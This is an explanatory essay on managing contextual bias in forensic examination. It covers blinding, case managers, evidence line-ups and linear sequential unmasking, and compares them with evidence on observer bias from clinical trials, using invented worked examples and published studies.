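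Weyermann and Roux themselves point out that doctors lead the investigation of their patients' health, whereas forensic scientists seldom lead a criminal investigation. The doctor who receives a scan report usually knows the patient's history, often because he wrote it on the request form, and he can ask the radiologist what she saw. Jurors may not know that the examiner knew about the confession.

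The problem can still occur in medicine. If the doctor has already allowed for the fever, his odds are 1 to 5. If the radiologist has also allowed for it, but her report reads as if the scan alone multiplied the odds by 50, he will arrive at 10 to 1 when the correct odds are even. A radiologist can prevent this by describing the shadow separately from her opinion about its cause, so that the doctor can see how much of her conclusion came from the scan.

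## How does blinding work, and what has it achieved?

Blinding means keeping information from the person who makes a judgement. An examiner who has heard about a confession cannot separate its influence from the strength of the prints. If she has not heard about it, its bias factor is 1. In the invented case, she would then report 1,000 whatever she believes about confessions, so nobody would need to find out what she believes.

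This protects her only from facts she doesn't know. She still needs the suspect's clear print for the comparison, and she may use it to fill gaps in a blurred trace. She may also expect a match because most of the suspects' prints she receives turn out to match. Withholding Mayfield's religion could not have prevented the original mistake, because the examiners made it before they learned his religion. Knowing a colleague's conclusion was a separate danger, which called for a different kind of blinding.

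### The case manager

*Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science*, a 2018 project summary published by the US Justice Department, describes a "case manager model" that divides the laboratory's work between two people. The manager may know everything about the case, while the examiner receives only what she needs for the analysis.

Suppose the trace in the invented case was on a bottle. The case manager reads the police file, including the confession, and talks to the detective about what the laboratory should examine. He gives the examiner the two prints and tells her the trace came from a curved surface. He holds back the confession, the suspect's criminal record and the results of any DNA test. She may learn the rest only after she has compared the prints and written down her conclusion. The court hears about the confession from the detective and about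 the prints from the examiner, so it counts the confession only once.

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for the Royal Statistical Society, recommends the same arrangement when a nurse or doctor is suspected of poisoning patients. The lead investigator acts as case manager and can give the toxicologist specimens from patients the suspect had access to and from patients the suspect did not, without revealing which are which. The toxicologist still learns how the hospital collected each specimen, since that may affect the result.

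The manager is not blinded. If he shares the detective's theory, he may request only the tests that could support it, and even an unbiased examiner can't make up for the tests that nobody ran. The model therefore protects against bias in interpreting evidence better than against bias in choosing what to examine.

### Blind verification

Many laboratories have a second examiner check an identification. In blind verification, she receives the same prints but not the first examiner's conclusion or notes. In the earlier example of two experts, a second match multiplied the odds by 18 if they worked separately, but by only about 1.6 if the second expert knew the first result.

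Removing the first examiner's name and conclusion from the file may not be enough to blind the second examiner. If a laboratory sends only identifications for verification, the second examiner can infer the first conclusion from the request itself. The case manager has to mix in some exclusions and inconclusive results, or present the prints as a new case, and both options take up examiners' time.

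In what the Justice Department summary calls blind re-examination, the first examiner may know the context, but a second examiner who doesn't know it repeats the key judgements. This suits work such as bloodstain analysis, where the first examiner may have visited the crime scene. If the two disagree, the laboratory knows that something has gone wrong, but not yet whether the cause was context or ordinary inconsistency.

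The large study of fingerprint examiners that Thompson used for his model gives some idea of what independent checking can catch. Five examiners made false identifications, in 0.1 per cent of the comparisons where that error was possible. False exclusions were much more common, at 7.5 per cent. The researchers compared different examiners' answers to the same pairs of prints and found that an independent second opinion would have caught every false identification and most of the false exclusions.

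That result is encouraging, but it depends on different examiners making different mistakes, which is less likely when two people's prints are as alike as Mayfield's and Daoud's. A blind verifier in the Mayfield case would still have had to find the resemblance independently.

### Evidence line-ups

A case manager can also hide which print belongs to the suspect by placing it among prints from other people, much as police place a suspect in a row of similar-looking people for an eyewitness. Quigley-McBride and Wells (2017), in *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination*, proposed these evidence line-ups for forensic comparisons.

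The case manager puts the suspect's print among several fillers, which are similar prints from people who could not have left the trace. A line-up usually has four or five fillers, according to *Examining the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Fingerprint Lineups using Fingerprint Matching Techniques*, an undergraduate thesis by Huang that Quigley-McBride co-supervised. They may come from people who were dead or in prison at the time of the crime. The examiner decides whether any of the prints matches the trace and, if so, which one. If she picks a filler, the laboratory knows at once that she has made a mistake.

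Huang argues that incriminating information cannot affect the examiner's decision about a line-up, because it doesn't tell her which print is the suspect's. This is slightly too strong, because a confession could still make her more willing to pick a print. Suppose that, without a line-up, she wrongly declares a match for 4 per cent of innocent suspects, and a confession raises this to 8 per cent. If she makes as many mistakes with a line-up of four equally similar prints, only a quarter of those mistakes will fall on the suspect. His risk is then 1 per cent without the confession and 2 per cent with it. The confession still doubles his risk, but from a much lower level, and three quarters of her mistakes fall on fillers, where the laboratory can detect them.

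A computer search of a fingerprint database also gives the examiner a list of similar prints, but none of the candidates is known to be innocent, so the list offers no such check. When the FBI's examiner picked Mayfield's print, nothing alerted him to the error.

In 2018 Quigley-McBride and Wells reported that line-ups neutralised the effect of contextual information on novices who compared fingerprints. Quigley-McBride repeated and extended that experiment in *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (2020). Line-ups again reduced the effect of suggestive information and protected innocent suspects from false matches. In a second experiment, line-ups were used only at the verification stage, which is cheaper, and they also reduced incorrect matches.

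Line-ups also have drawbacks. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that measured them. The first had 347 university students and the second 105 forensic science students, only two of whom had ever worked as fingerprint examiners. Participants compared eight crime-scene prints either with the suspect's print alone or with a line-up of the suspect's print and three fillers. The suspect's print matched in half the sets.

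| Participants' decision | Students, suspect's print only | Students, line-up | Forensic students, suspect's print only | Forensic students, line-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspect's print matches** | | | | |
| Chose the suspect's print | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Chose a filler | – | 40.8% | – | 35.2% |
| Said "no match" | 32.3% | 20.7% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| **Suspect's print does not match** | | | | |
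| Chose the suspect's print | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Chose a filler | – | 60.1% | – | 53.1% |
| Said "no match" | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |

Line-ups cut false matches to innocent suspects by more than half in both experiments, because participants who chose wrongly mostly chose fillers, the other prints in the line-up. The line-ups did not make participants more careful. When no print matched, the university students picked one from the line-up 73 per cent of the time, about twice as often as they declared a match when they saw only the suspect's print.

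Line-ups made a match with the suspect stronger evidence of guilt. Among the university students, its likelihood ratio rose from 1.9 (67.7/35.7) to 2.9 (38.5/13.2). But a conclusion of "no match" became weaker evidence of innocence, dividing the odds of the suspect's guilt by 1.3 when participants saw a line-up, compared with 2.0 when they saw only his print. Line-ups therefore help protect an innocent suspect from a false match but make it harder for the examination to clear him.

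Among the university students tested by Rath and colleagues, confidence in matches exceeded accuracy by 28 percentage points with line-ups, compared with less than one point without them. The researchers had expected line-ups to reduce overconfidence, because participants who picked a filler immediately learned that it belonged to an innocent person. Comparing four prints is harder than comparing one, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks. The experiments did not include a confession or other biasing story, so they provide better evidence about the drawbacks of line-ups than about how well line-ups protect against context.

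Working fingerprint examiners became more cautious when given line-ups, whereas the students had guessed. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* (2020), Kukucka and colleagues gave 43 experienced examiners either single suspect prints or line-ups. With line-ups, the examiners made fewer correct identifications and reached more inconclusive results. Errors were rare, but line-ups occasionally revealed one that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

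It is also difficult to find fillers that would challenge an expert. If the suspect's print is the only one that looks remotely like the trace, the examiner can tell which print is the suspect's. Huang wrote a program to choose similar prints from a public collection of just over 1,900. The program could distinguish matching from non-matching prints with about 85 per cent accuracy. The fingerprint expert who tried the resulting line-ups had to examine the details carefully, but Huang still found it hard to make the line-ups difficult enough and concluded that a much larger collection was necessary. However, a very large collection could include a filler that resembles the trace as closely as Mayfield's print did, and an examiner could choose it instead of the true source.

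### Blinding in working laboratories

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) reports that some crime laboratories withhold task-irrelevant information, so that a fingerprint examiner may see nothing about a case except the prints. In 2013, Found and Ganas described a system for managing context in handwriting casework, and in 2016 Mattijssen and colleagues described one for firearms. But Quigley-McBride wrote in 2020 that laboratories used none of the recommended solutions consistently. Published figures on how many laboratories have adopted them, and on how their error rates changed afterwards, are hard to find.

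The Houston Forensic Science Center, one of the largest crime laboratories in the United States, has adopted a related practice called blind testing. Its staff slip invented cases with known answers into examiners' ordinary work. The examiners do not know which cases are tests, so they have no reason to take special care. Blind testing can measure how often examiners err under normal conditions, including whatever context they normally receive, but it does not withhold that context from them. According to Albright and colleagues, many practitioners had thought such testing too difficult or even impossible. The hardest part is making fake evidence as dirty and damaged as real evidence.

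One experiment found no benefit from blinding. *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024) reports giving fingerprint experts and students different amounts of information about a case before they compared fingerprints and shoeprints. Neither withholding all the case information nor removing only the irrelevant parts affected their judgements. Blinding can only help when the information would otherwise bias people, so this result adds to the evidence that ordinary case information often has little effect. It doesn't show that blinding fails when the information is strong enough to influence people, as the Mayfield story apparently was.

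### Unblinded assessors in medical trials

Clinical trials provide a larger test of blinding. The person who judges whether each patient has improved may know who received the new treatment. The treatment may make healing more likely, just as a confession makes guilt more likely, but it does not change what a healed wound looks like.

Some trials have used two assessors for the same outcome, one who knew which treatment each patient had received and one who did not. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. Most involved surgery or another procedure, and the assessors had to make subjective judgements, such as whether a fracture had healed.

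For each trial, the researchers calculated an odds ratio, the odds that treatment failed in the treated group divided by the same odds in the control group. A figure of 0.5 means that the new treatment halved the odds of failure. They then compared the two assessors:

ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from the unblinded assessor / odds ratio from the blinded assessor

On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the odds ratio from blinded assessors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. If a blinded assessor's judgements gave an odds ratio of 0.5, an unblinded assessor's would typically give 0.32, making the treatment look considerably better than it was. Unblinded assessors recorded 18 per cent fewer failures than blinded ones in the control groups and 35 per cent fewer in the treated groups.

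The bias would have been hard to notice from individual patients. In the trials with suitable data, the two kinds of assessor typically agreed on 78 per cent of patients. Reclassifying about 3 per cent of patients in a typical trial would have removed the difference between the two estimates of the treatment's effect. A forensic laboratory whose examiners usually agree could similarly miss a small bias that always favours the same side.

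A second review covered outcomes measured on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2013), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes*, found 16 trials with usable data from 2,854 patients. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 68 per cent on average, though the confidence interval ran from 14 to 230 per cent. The difference amounted to 0.23 standard deviations of the scale. A standard conversion puts this on the same footing as the first review:

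e^(−0.23 × π/√3) ≈ 0.66

which is almost the same as the 0.64 for yes-or-no outcomes.

### Why MetaBLIND found no average effect

A much larger study seems to contradict these reviews. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as the MetaBLIND study, analysed 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses. A meta-analysis combines trials of the same question, so the researchers could compare blinded and unblinded trials within each one. For subjective outcomes judged by an assessor, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95 per cent credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), based on 397 trials from 46 meta-analyses. The researchers also found no clear average effect from blinding patients or healthcare providers.

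Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgements of essentially the same patients, so little differed except what the assessor knew. MetaBLIND compared separate trials, which can also differ in their patients, doses and quality. For example, the odds that a trial had properly concealed which treatment the next patient would receive were about three times as high when its assessors were blinded.

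However, such differences do not easily explain the result. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that unblinded trials also tend to have other flaws, which should make their treatments look better and so exaggerate the apparent effect of blinding. Adjusting for several of these flaws, one at a time, made little difference.

Errors in classifying the trials are a more promising explanation. Published reports often don't say exactly who was blind, so the researchers usually assumed that everyone was blind in a placebo-controlled trial described as "double blind", and that nobody was blind if the report didn't mention blinding. Mixing up some blinded and unblinded trials would pull the ratio towards 1. The researchers had planned to repeat the analysis with only the trials whose status was certain, but there were too few.

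The trials may also have differed in how easily bias could enter. Procedures and highly subjective outcomes dominated the 2012 review, whereas more than half of the 46 meta-analyses in MetaBLIND concerned drugs and only one concerned surgery. A surgeon judging the results of an operation may hope for success more strongly than someone measuring the effect of a pill. But MetaBLIND found no sign of a larger bias for its most subjective outcomes, where the ratio was 1.10, with a wide interval from 0.75 to 1.63.

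Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. The 2012 interval ends at 0.96 and MetaBLIND's begins at 0.86, so a true average between those figures (an exaggeration of 4 to 14 per cent) would be compatible with both. Biases in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In the 2012 review, the ratio for individual trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, although much of that spread came from small samples.

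Other comparisons between trials have found a difference. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* covers 224 trials of oral health treatments and reports estimated effects 0.19 standard deviations larger in trials that did not blind both patients and assessors. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a ratio of 0.68 for side effects when participants knew their treatment. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, describe the evidence as inconsistent.

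The trials with two assessors are better evidence on whether irrelevant knowledge changes an expert's judgement, because they isolate the effect of that knowledge. MetaBLIND gives reason to doubt that the bias is as large in a typical trial. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend keeping blinding as a safeguard until someone replicates their study.

### Objections to blinding

American forensic pathologists have strongly opposed context management. They argue that any part of a case may be relevant to a dead person's medical history, and that only a forensic pathologist can judge which parts are. The first claim has some merit, because a pathologist may need to know about medicines found beside the body or how long the person had been ill. A case manager without medical training might withhold something important.

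But the manager could be a pathologist too. The report for the Royal Statistical Society also distinguishes completing a death certificate, when a pathologist is expected to consider all the circumstances, from giving evidence about a suspected murder, when she should leave it to the court to consider the suspect's access to the patient. For such evidence, she can record her medical opinion before learning about the suspect. The delay is only a small inconvenience to her, and the court can see what she thought without that information.

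Sometimes the evidence itself reveals the context. A handwriting examiner can see from a threatening letter what kind of crime she is dealing with, and *Biased and Biasing* lists the evidence among eight sources of bias. Medical researchers face the same difficulty. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to leave out trials in which X-rays showed a ceramic implant, because the supposedly blind assessor could see which treatment the patient had received. A case manager can often help by sending a photograph of the print without the bloodstained object around it, but he can't remove the words from a letter without removing the handwriting.

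An examiner who sees only prints still remembers other cases. In experiments with no case information, a print's resemblance to ones people had seen before still affected their accuracy. Blinding cannot remove that influence, although a second examiner with different experience may not share it.

Staffing is a practical obstacle, especially in small laboratories. Someone has to prepare line-ups, and blind verification needs a second examiner who has not heard colleagues discussing the case. Two examiners can act as each other's case manager, and a laboratory with only one could exchange cases with another laboratory. Such a laboratory could also reserve blind verification for ambiguous prints and serious charges, where a mistake is most likely or most harmful. Cost and habit can delay even a well-established safeguard, as they have in medicine. One study that Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite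 found that 90 per cent of orthopaedic trauma trials had no blinded assessment of outcomes.

A blind examiner may also fail to ask a useful question. If she doesn't know that the suspect works in the building, she may not ask whether the print could be older than the crime. The case manager should ask it for her. She should also be able to request further facts, with a written record of what she learned and when. Releasing information in stages can allow her to consider such questions without seeing everything at the start.

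### Official guidance

The official guidance that deals most directly with irrelevant information is advisory. The National Commission on Forensic Science had no power over laboratories, and it no longer exists. The report for the Royal Statistical Society recommends blinding wherever practicable. It also recommends that experts tell the court when they have used blinding, and explain why if they have not.

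The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard that many forensic laboratories follow for accreditation, requires a laboratory to identify risks to its impartiality and show how it removes or reduces them. Its examples concern relationships such as ownership, finances and contracts, and it does not require case managers, blind verification or line-ups. A laboratory can therefore be accredited while its examiners still read about confessions in the request form.

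Courts can create a stronger incentive, as the Oregon court did when it excluded a firearms verification that was not blind. Laboratories may also gain credibility by adopting blinding voluntarily. The report for the Royal Statistical Society cites research by Thompson and Scurich in which blinding made forensic evidence more credible, particularly to people who understood that the evidence depended partly on an expert's subjective judgement.

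## How does sequencing information work, and does it protect?

Sequencing is a safeguard against bias from information that an expert needs. A fingerprint examiner can do her job without hearing about a confession, but she has to see the suspect's print. That could also bias her, because she may read the print's features into the blurred parts of the trace. With sequencing, someone decides in advance what she will see and in what order, and she writes down her judgement at each stage before she learns anything more.

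### Why order matters

The order of the evidence would make no difference to a person who combined it perfectly. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by one likelihood ratio after another, so in the invented case

1/100 × 20 × 1,000 = 1/100 × 1,000 × 20 = 200

whether the confession or the fingerprint comes first.

People interpret each new item in light of what they already believe. A fingerprint examiner may call a smudged patch unreadable if she studies it before seeing anyone's print, but may find a ridge ending there if she has just seen one at the same place in the suspect's print. For the same reason, *Biased and Biasing* recommends that jurors first hear a disputed recording without its transcript. A witness watching footage should likewise say whether he recognises anyone, instead of looking for a named suspect.

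Early opinions can also persist. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict before their final one. Those who first leaned towards innocence tended to acquit in the end, although some may simply have found the whole case weak. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early information has more influence than late information, and a recency effect when the reverse is true.

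Experiments with mock legal cases more often find a recency effect, in which later evidence has more influence. In *Law and order effects* (2022), 407 law students read about a murder, followed by incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. Late evidence had more influence on how likely the students thought it was that the suspect was guilty, although the researchers had predicted that early evidence would count most. The order did not change how many students convicted. Asking people halfway through which way they lean does not seem to remove the recency effect.

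Seeing the relevant evidence first gives an expert some protection from later information if first impressions dominate. But if the latest information dominates, withholding an irrelevant fact until just before the final judgement could make it more influential. Sequencing is therefore safest when the expert completes a judgement before seeing the next item and cannot freely revise it afterwards.

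### Sequential unmasking for DNA

In *Sequential Unmasking*, Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008) proposed such a procedure for DNA analysis. A DNA test detects genetic variants, called alleles, at several places in the genome and shows each as a peak on a chart. A person has two alleles at each place, and the two may be the same. If a sample contains DNA from several people, the analyst has to work out which alleles could belong to whom.

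Under sequential unmasking, the analyst first interprets the crime-scene sample without knowing anyone's profile. She records the alleles, the number of contributors and the chance that the test missed an allele, and she lists which alleles would include or exclude a person. A case manager then shows her the profile of anyone whose DNA she would expect to find in the sample, such as the victim of a sexual assault. She works out which alleles the unknown contributor could have left and calculates what share of the population could be that contributor. She sees the suspect's profile only after recording that figure.

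An invented example shows why the figure has to come first. At one place in the genome, a sample from two people has clear peaks for alleles 12, 14 and 15 and a faint peak for 17. The victim has 12 and 14. If the faint peak is real, the attacker has 15 and 17. If it is noise, the attacker has 15 and either a second 15 or an allele hidden behind one of the victim's. Suppose that alleles 12 and 14 each make up 15 per cent of all alleles in the population at that place, allele 15 makes up 10 per cent and allele 17 makes up 20 per cent. The share of people who would fit is then

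faint peak real: 2 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 4%

faint peak noise: 0.10² + 2 × 0.10 × (0.15 + 0.15) = 7%

An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile can interpret the faint peak whichever way fits him. She would then include 11 per cent of innocent people while telling the court that only 4 or 7 per cent of the population would fit. If she interprets the peak before she sees his profile, the figure she reports is correct.

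Krane and colleagues pointed out that laboratories already interpret samples this way in "cold hit" cases, where there is no suspect until a database search finds one. The biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed with their aim but objected that nobody knew how often such bias occurred, so laboratories that adopted the procedure would not know whether it had done any good. Krane and colleagues replied that it would be foolish to assume, without research, that DNA analysts were immune to an effect that psychologists had found in many other settings. Another critic, Brent Ostrum, found that several of the forensic studies they had cited tested only students, and that in the two small experiments on fingerprint experts, decisions had mostly shifted towards exclusion. Neither critic argued that the procedure would do harm, but Wells's complaint about the lack of evidence still applies to its successors.

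### Linear sequential unmasking, step by step

Sequential unmasking let analysts change their reading of the crime-scene evidence after seeing a reference sample, as long as they documented the change. Dror, Thompson, Meissner and several of the people behind the original proposal considered this too permissive in a 2015 letter, *Context Management Toolbox*. In their version, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), the examiner works from the evidence to the suspect and has only limited freedom to revise that first reading.

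In the invented case, with the trace on a bottle, the procedure might run as follows.

1. The examiner receives the trace and learns that it came from a curved surface. She marks eight features and codes her confidence in each by colour, with six green for certain and two red for questionable. She notes that one patch is unreadable.
2. The case manager gives her the suspect's print. She now thinks that one of the red marks was only dirt, and she sees a ridge ending in the patch she had called unreadable. She logs both changes and gives her reasons.
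3. She also wants to change one of the green marks. Because she had been certain of it, a second examiner who has not seen the suspect's print checks that part of the trace first.
4. She records her conclusion, a likelihood ratio of 1,000, before she receives any further relevant information, such as the fact that a database search produced the suspect's name. The confession never reaches her.

Dror and colleagues wanted to allow some changes, because a reference print can alert an examiner to something she overlooked, but they suggested several ways to limit them. A laboratory could cap the number of changes at a proportion of the original marks, let examiners add marks but not delete them, or prohibit changes to marks made with high confidence. If an examiner is unsure about many features, several examiners could read the trace independently and agree on an interpretation before any of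 them sees the suspect's print.

The Mayfield case shows how differently these rules can work. The first FBI examiner marked seven features and changed his reading of five of them after he saw Mayfield's print. A cap of one fifth would have let him change only one. A rule against deleting marks would have preserved all seven original readings, but he could still have added the five features that later proved to have no counterpart on Daoud's finger. An examiner who fills gaps from the reference print is adding features, so an add-only rule allows this. The confidence rule has a similar weakness unless examiners also rate how sure they are that a patch is unreadable.

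These limits might not have prevented the false match, since as many as ten features fitted both men. They also apply only to the reading of the trace, and the FBI's examiners explained away the section that did not fit Mayfield later, when they compared the two prints. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI nevertheless adopted a linear procedure, partly in response to the findings on the case.

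Examiners may also adapt to the rules. The economist Roger Koppl, who had signed the 2008 letter, later asked whether adding confidence ratings would improve on plain sequential unmasking. Biedermann and Gittelson (2019) report in *Commentary on "Strategic choice in linear sequential unmasking"* that he concluded it depends on how the laboratory is organised and how it treats errors. For example, if changing a green mark brings a review and perhaps a reprimand, a cautious examiner can mark everything red to keep her freedom to revise. Her ratings would then no longer show how certain she was.

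### Which information should come first?

LSU was designed for comparing a trace with a reference sample, where the trace obviously comes first. Pathologists and crime scene investigators have no such pair, so in 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, for any kind of expert decision. LSU-E also aims to make experts more consistent, since even without bias they often reach different conclusions from the same evidence. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which fingerprint examiners who saw the same prints twice changed their conclusion 10 per cent of the time.

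LSU-E orders information by three criteria:

- **Biasing power** is how strongly the information might push the expert towards a particular conclusion.
- **Objectivity** is how little its meaning depends on the beliefs and feelings of the person who interprets it.
- **Relevance** is how essential it is to the task.

The expert starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet on which a case manager or examiner rates each item from 1 to 5 on each one. They reversed two of the scales so that a low rating is always better. The table shows some of the ratings they suggest for fingerprint work.

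| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The suspect's print, compared on its own | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rankings from a computer search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| A colleague's decision about the same prints | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The examiner should see the trace first and never hear about the confession. The computer rankings are harder to place in the sequence, because the examiner may have to know about the search but tends to favour the top-ranked candidate. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that another analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner would see the real rankings only after her initial analysis, and if she then changed her mind, she would have to document and justify the change.

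The worksheet does not settle what to do when the criteria conflict. Quigley-McBride and colleagues say a laboratory could set a cut-off rating above which examiners never receive an item, but they do not specify the cut-off. The ratings are also judgements, and experienced people can disagree about them. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse. The psychologists had worked on an average of 119 such cases. The file contained a video of the police interview with the child, its transcript and a statement from the suspect.

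Otgaar and colleagues argue that, under LSU-E, the video should come first, then the transcript and then the suspect's statement. Only 16 of the 52 respondents chose that order, while 19 preferred the transcript first, the video second and the suspect's statement last. Those who began with the video considered it the most accurate and least biased record. Some of the others thought the video more biasing than the transcript, because the child's visible emotions might sway them. Three psychologists wanted to read the suspect's statement first, which could help them think of alternative explanations. The survey shows that the criteria do not yet produce agreement, but it did not test which order leads to better assessments.

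Misjudging which information is relevant can be more serious than revealing it in the wrong order. Freeman and Strömmer's *Letter to the Editor* (2021) discusses the death of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer had pinned to the ground with a knee on his neck. The pathologist chose not to watch the widely seen video before the autopsy, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are a starting point for the autopsy and that nobody should hide them at any stage. Their objection is strong where the circumstances determine what pathologists should look for, because they cannot restart a dissection. It is weaker where pathologists are interpreting their findings, because they could record their interpretation before watching the video.

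They also suggest identifying biasing facts by imagining the same events with different people. If a large Black man had knelt on the neck of a slight white woman, would the pathologist still have considered the drug in her blood a possible cause of death? A fact that would change the answer without changing the medical evidence, such as the race or occupation of those involved, is one to withhold.

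### Preventing bias and recording it

Sequencing can prevent bias in a judgement that the expert completes before she learns the biasing fact. It can also preserve that judgement so that other people can compare it with what she says later. A procedure may preserve the judgement well even if it fails to prevent bias.

Suppose a case manager makes a mistake, and the examiner hears about the confession after she has recorded a likelihood ratio of 1,000. She looks at the prints again and now puts the ratio at 5,000. A final report of 5,000 on its own could not show how much of the figure came from the prints. With the earlier record, anyone can calculate

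5,000 / 1,000 = 5

and see that her judgement rose fivefold after she heard about the confession. The court can use the 1,000. She doesn't have to estimate how far the confession influenced her, and neither does anyone else.

The fivefold change only roughly measures bias in a single case. Some of it may be ordinary inconsistency, and some may be justified if she learned something relevant at the same time. A laboratory could separate these causes by having some examiners repeat the comparison after hearing the confession and others after hearing nothing. Over many cases, the first group's average change beyond the second's would estimate the bias factor for confessions.

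The Mayfield case had a record of this kind by accident, because the first examiner had to mark the print before the computer could search for candidates. The Inspector General later used those markings to expose the backward reasoning. But nobody at the FBI compared them with the examiner's revised markings in time, so the record alone did not protect Mayfield. Dror and colleagues likewise say that logging changes does not rule out bias and "only makes that possibility more transparent".

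The conditions in which the expert made a record can also bias it. If a detective told her about the confession before she opened the file, the 1,000 she recorded already includes its influence. She may expect a match because most of her cases end in one. And a record made from the trace alone preserves her reading of its features but not a judgement of how well they fit the suspect's print, because she has not seen it yet.

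### An experiment on risk assessment

In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere tested whether sequencing prevents bias. To their knowledge, this was the first experiment on sequencing in criminal risk assessment, where an expert judges how likely an offender is to commit another crime.

The 308 participants were mostly students and other lay people, and 259 of them had no experience of real risk assessments. They watched a short video about a risk scale that uses an offender's age at release and criminal history. Then they applied four of its six items to a fictional man sentenced to four years in prison for raping a colleague. Used correctly, the scale put his risk below average, with a 12 per cent chance of another violent or sexual offence within five years.

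Oberlader and Verschuere randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read only the facts needed for the scale. Before using the scale, a second group also read facts that the scale does not use but that made the man seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. The third, sequenced group read these extra facts only after completing the scale. All participants learned what the correct score meant, then said whether their own assessment of the man's risk would be equal to the score (coded as 1), above or below it (2), or strongly above or below it (3).

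| Group | Participants | Average departure from the score (1 to 3) | Share who departed from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 106 | 1.58 | 48% |
| All facts before the scale | 99 | 1.82 | 76% |
| Irrelevant facts after the scale | 103 | 1.85 | 72% |

Nearly everyone who departed from the score put the risk higher. The irrelevant facts clearly increased departures from the score. When the researchers stopped collecting data, the results were about 23 times as probable if the facts had this effect as if they had none (Bayes factor 22.76). Sequencing did not help. The results were 6.45 times as probable if it made no difference as if it reduced the bias. In the final sample, after exclusions, the two Bayes factors were 21.53 and 7.55.

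The participants' explanations fit these results. In each of the two groups that read the extra facts, 70 people gave a classifiable reason for putting the risk above the score. In the group that read everything at once, 56 of the 70 cited details such as the lack of empathy, as did 53 of the 70 in the sequenced group. Starting with an unbiased score did not stop people from using the extra facts a few minutes later.

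Sequencing may still have a small benefit. Oberlader and Verschuere estimate that the extra facts shifted assessments by about 0.40 standard deviations, and their credible interval for the effect of sequencing includes reductions of up to 0.29. Among participants who had used the scale correctly, the evidence against a benefit was weak (Bayes factor 2.75).

### What the result means for LSU

The sequenced group read the irrelevant facts before making the final assessment, so the experiment tested whether an early, unbiased score protects a later judgement. Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who both helped to develop LSU-E, pointed out in a published commentary that under LSU the examiner should never receive irrelevant facts. They also criticised the researchers for telling participants the correct score, which no real assessor would learn, and for not measuring how opinions changed during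 the experiment.

Oberlader and Verschuere answer these points in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025). They gave all participants the correct score so that everyone would start from the same point. They delayed the irrelevant facts instead of removing them because a forensic psychologist usually has to read the whole file, and nobody can say in advance which parts matter. German law also requires experts to assess the risk of reoffending case by case.

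That is a good defence of the experiment as a test of psychological practice, but it also limits how far the result applies to fingerprints. Nobody told the participants that the extra facts were irrelevant. Although the scale did not include them, a person asked for an overall view of the man's risk might reasonably think that his lack of empathy mattered. An examiner comparing two prints has a narrower question to answer, and under LSU she answers it before she learns more.

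The part of the experiment closest to LSU is the score participants worked out themselves before they learned the correct one. At that point, the sequenced group and the group with only relevant facts had read the same material. Of these 209 people, 165 (79 per cent) applied the scale correctly, compared with 67 of the 99 (68 per cent) who had already read the irrelevant facts. If the irrelevant facts made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about four times in 100. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and the longer text may have distracted people without biasing them. Still, the result suggests that a judgement recorded before exposure to irrelevant facts can be better than one made afterwards, even when the final assessment shows no benefit.

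The experiment is therefore evidence against sequencing as a way to protect a final, overall judgement, but it doesn't reduce the value of the earlier record. If the court had received only the final assessments, it would have gained nothing from the better order. Oberlader and Verschuere suggest rules for when an assessor may depart from the score and by how much, which would give the early result some influence over the final judgement.

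### Mental health assessments and the missing tests

Other researchers are adapting LSU-E to psychiatry and psychology, though the evidence is thin. DiCiro and Sreenivasan (2025), in *Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases*, propose it for evaluations such as whether a defendant is fit to stand trial. In their example, a referral states that hospital staff suspect the defendant of faking his symptoms. An evaluator who reads this first may look for signs of faking and miss a real illness. With sequencing, she could examine him and record the symptoms she observes before reading about the suspicion. She would eventually need to consider it, since detecting faked symptoms is part of her task. DiCiro and Sreenivasan cite a systematic review in which most studies described biases in this field and few described effective remedies.

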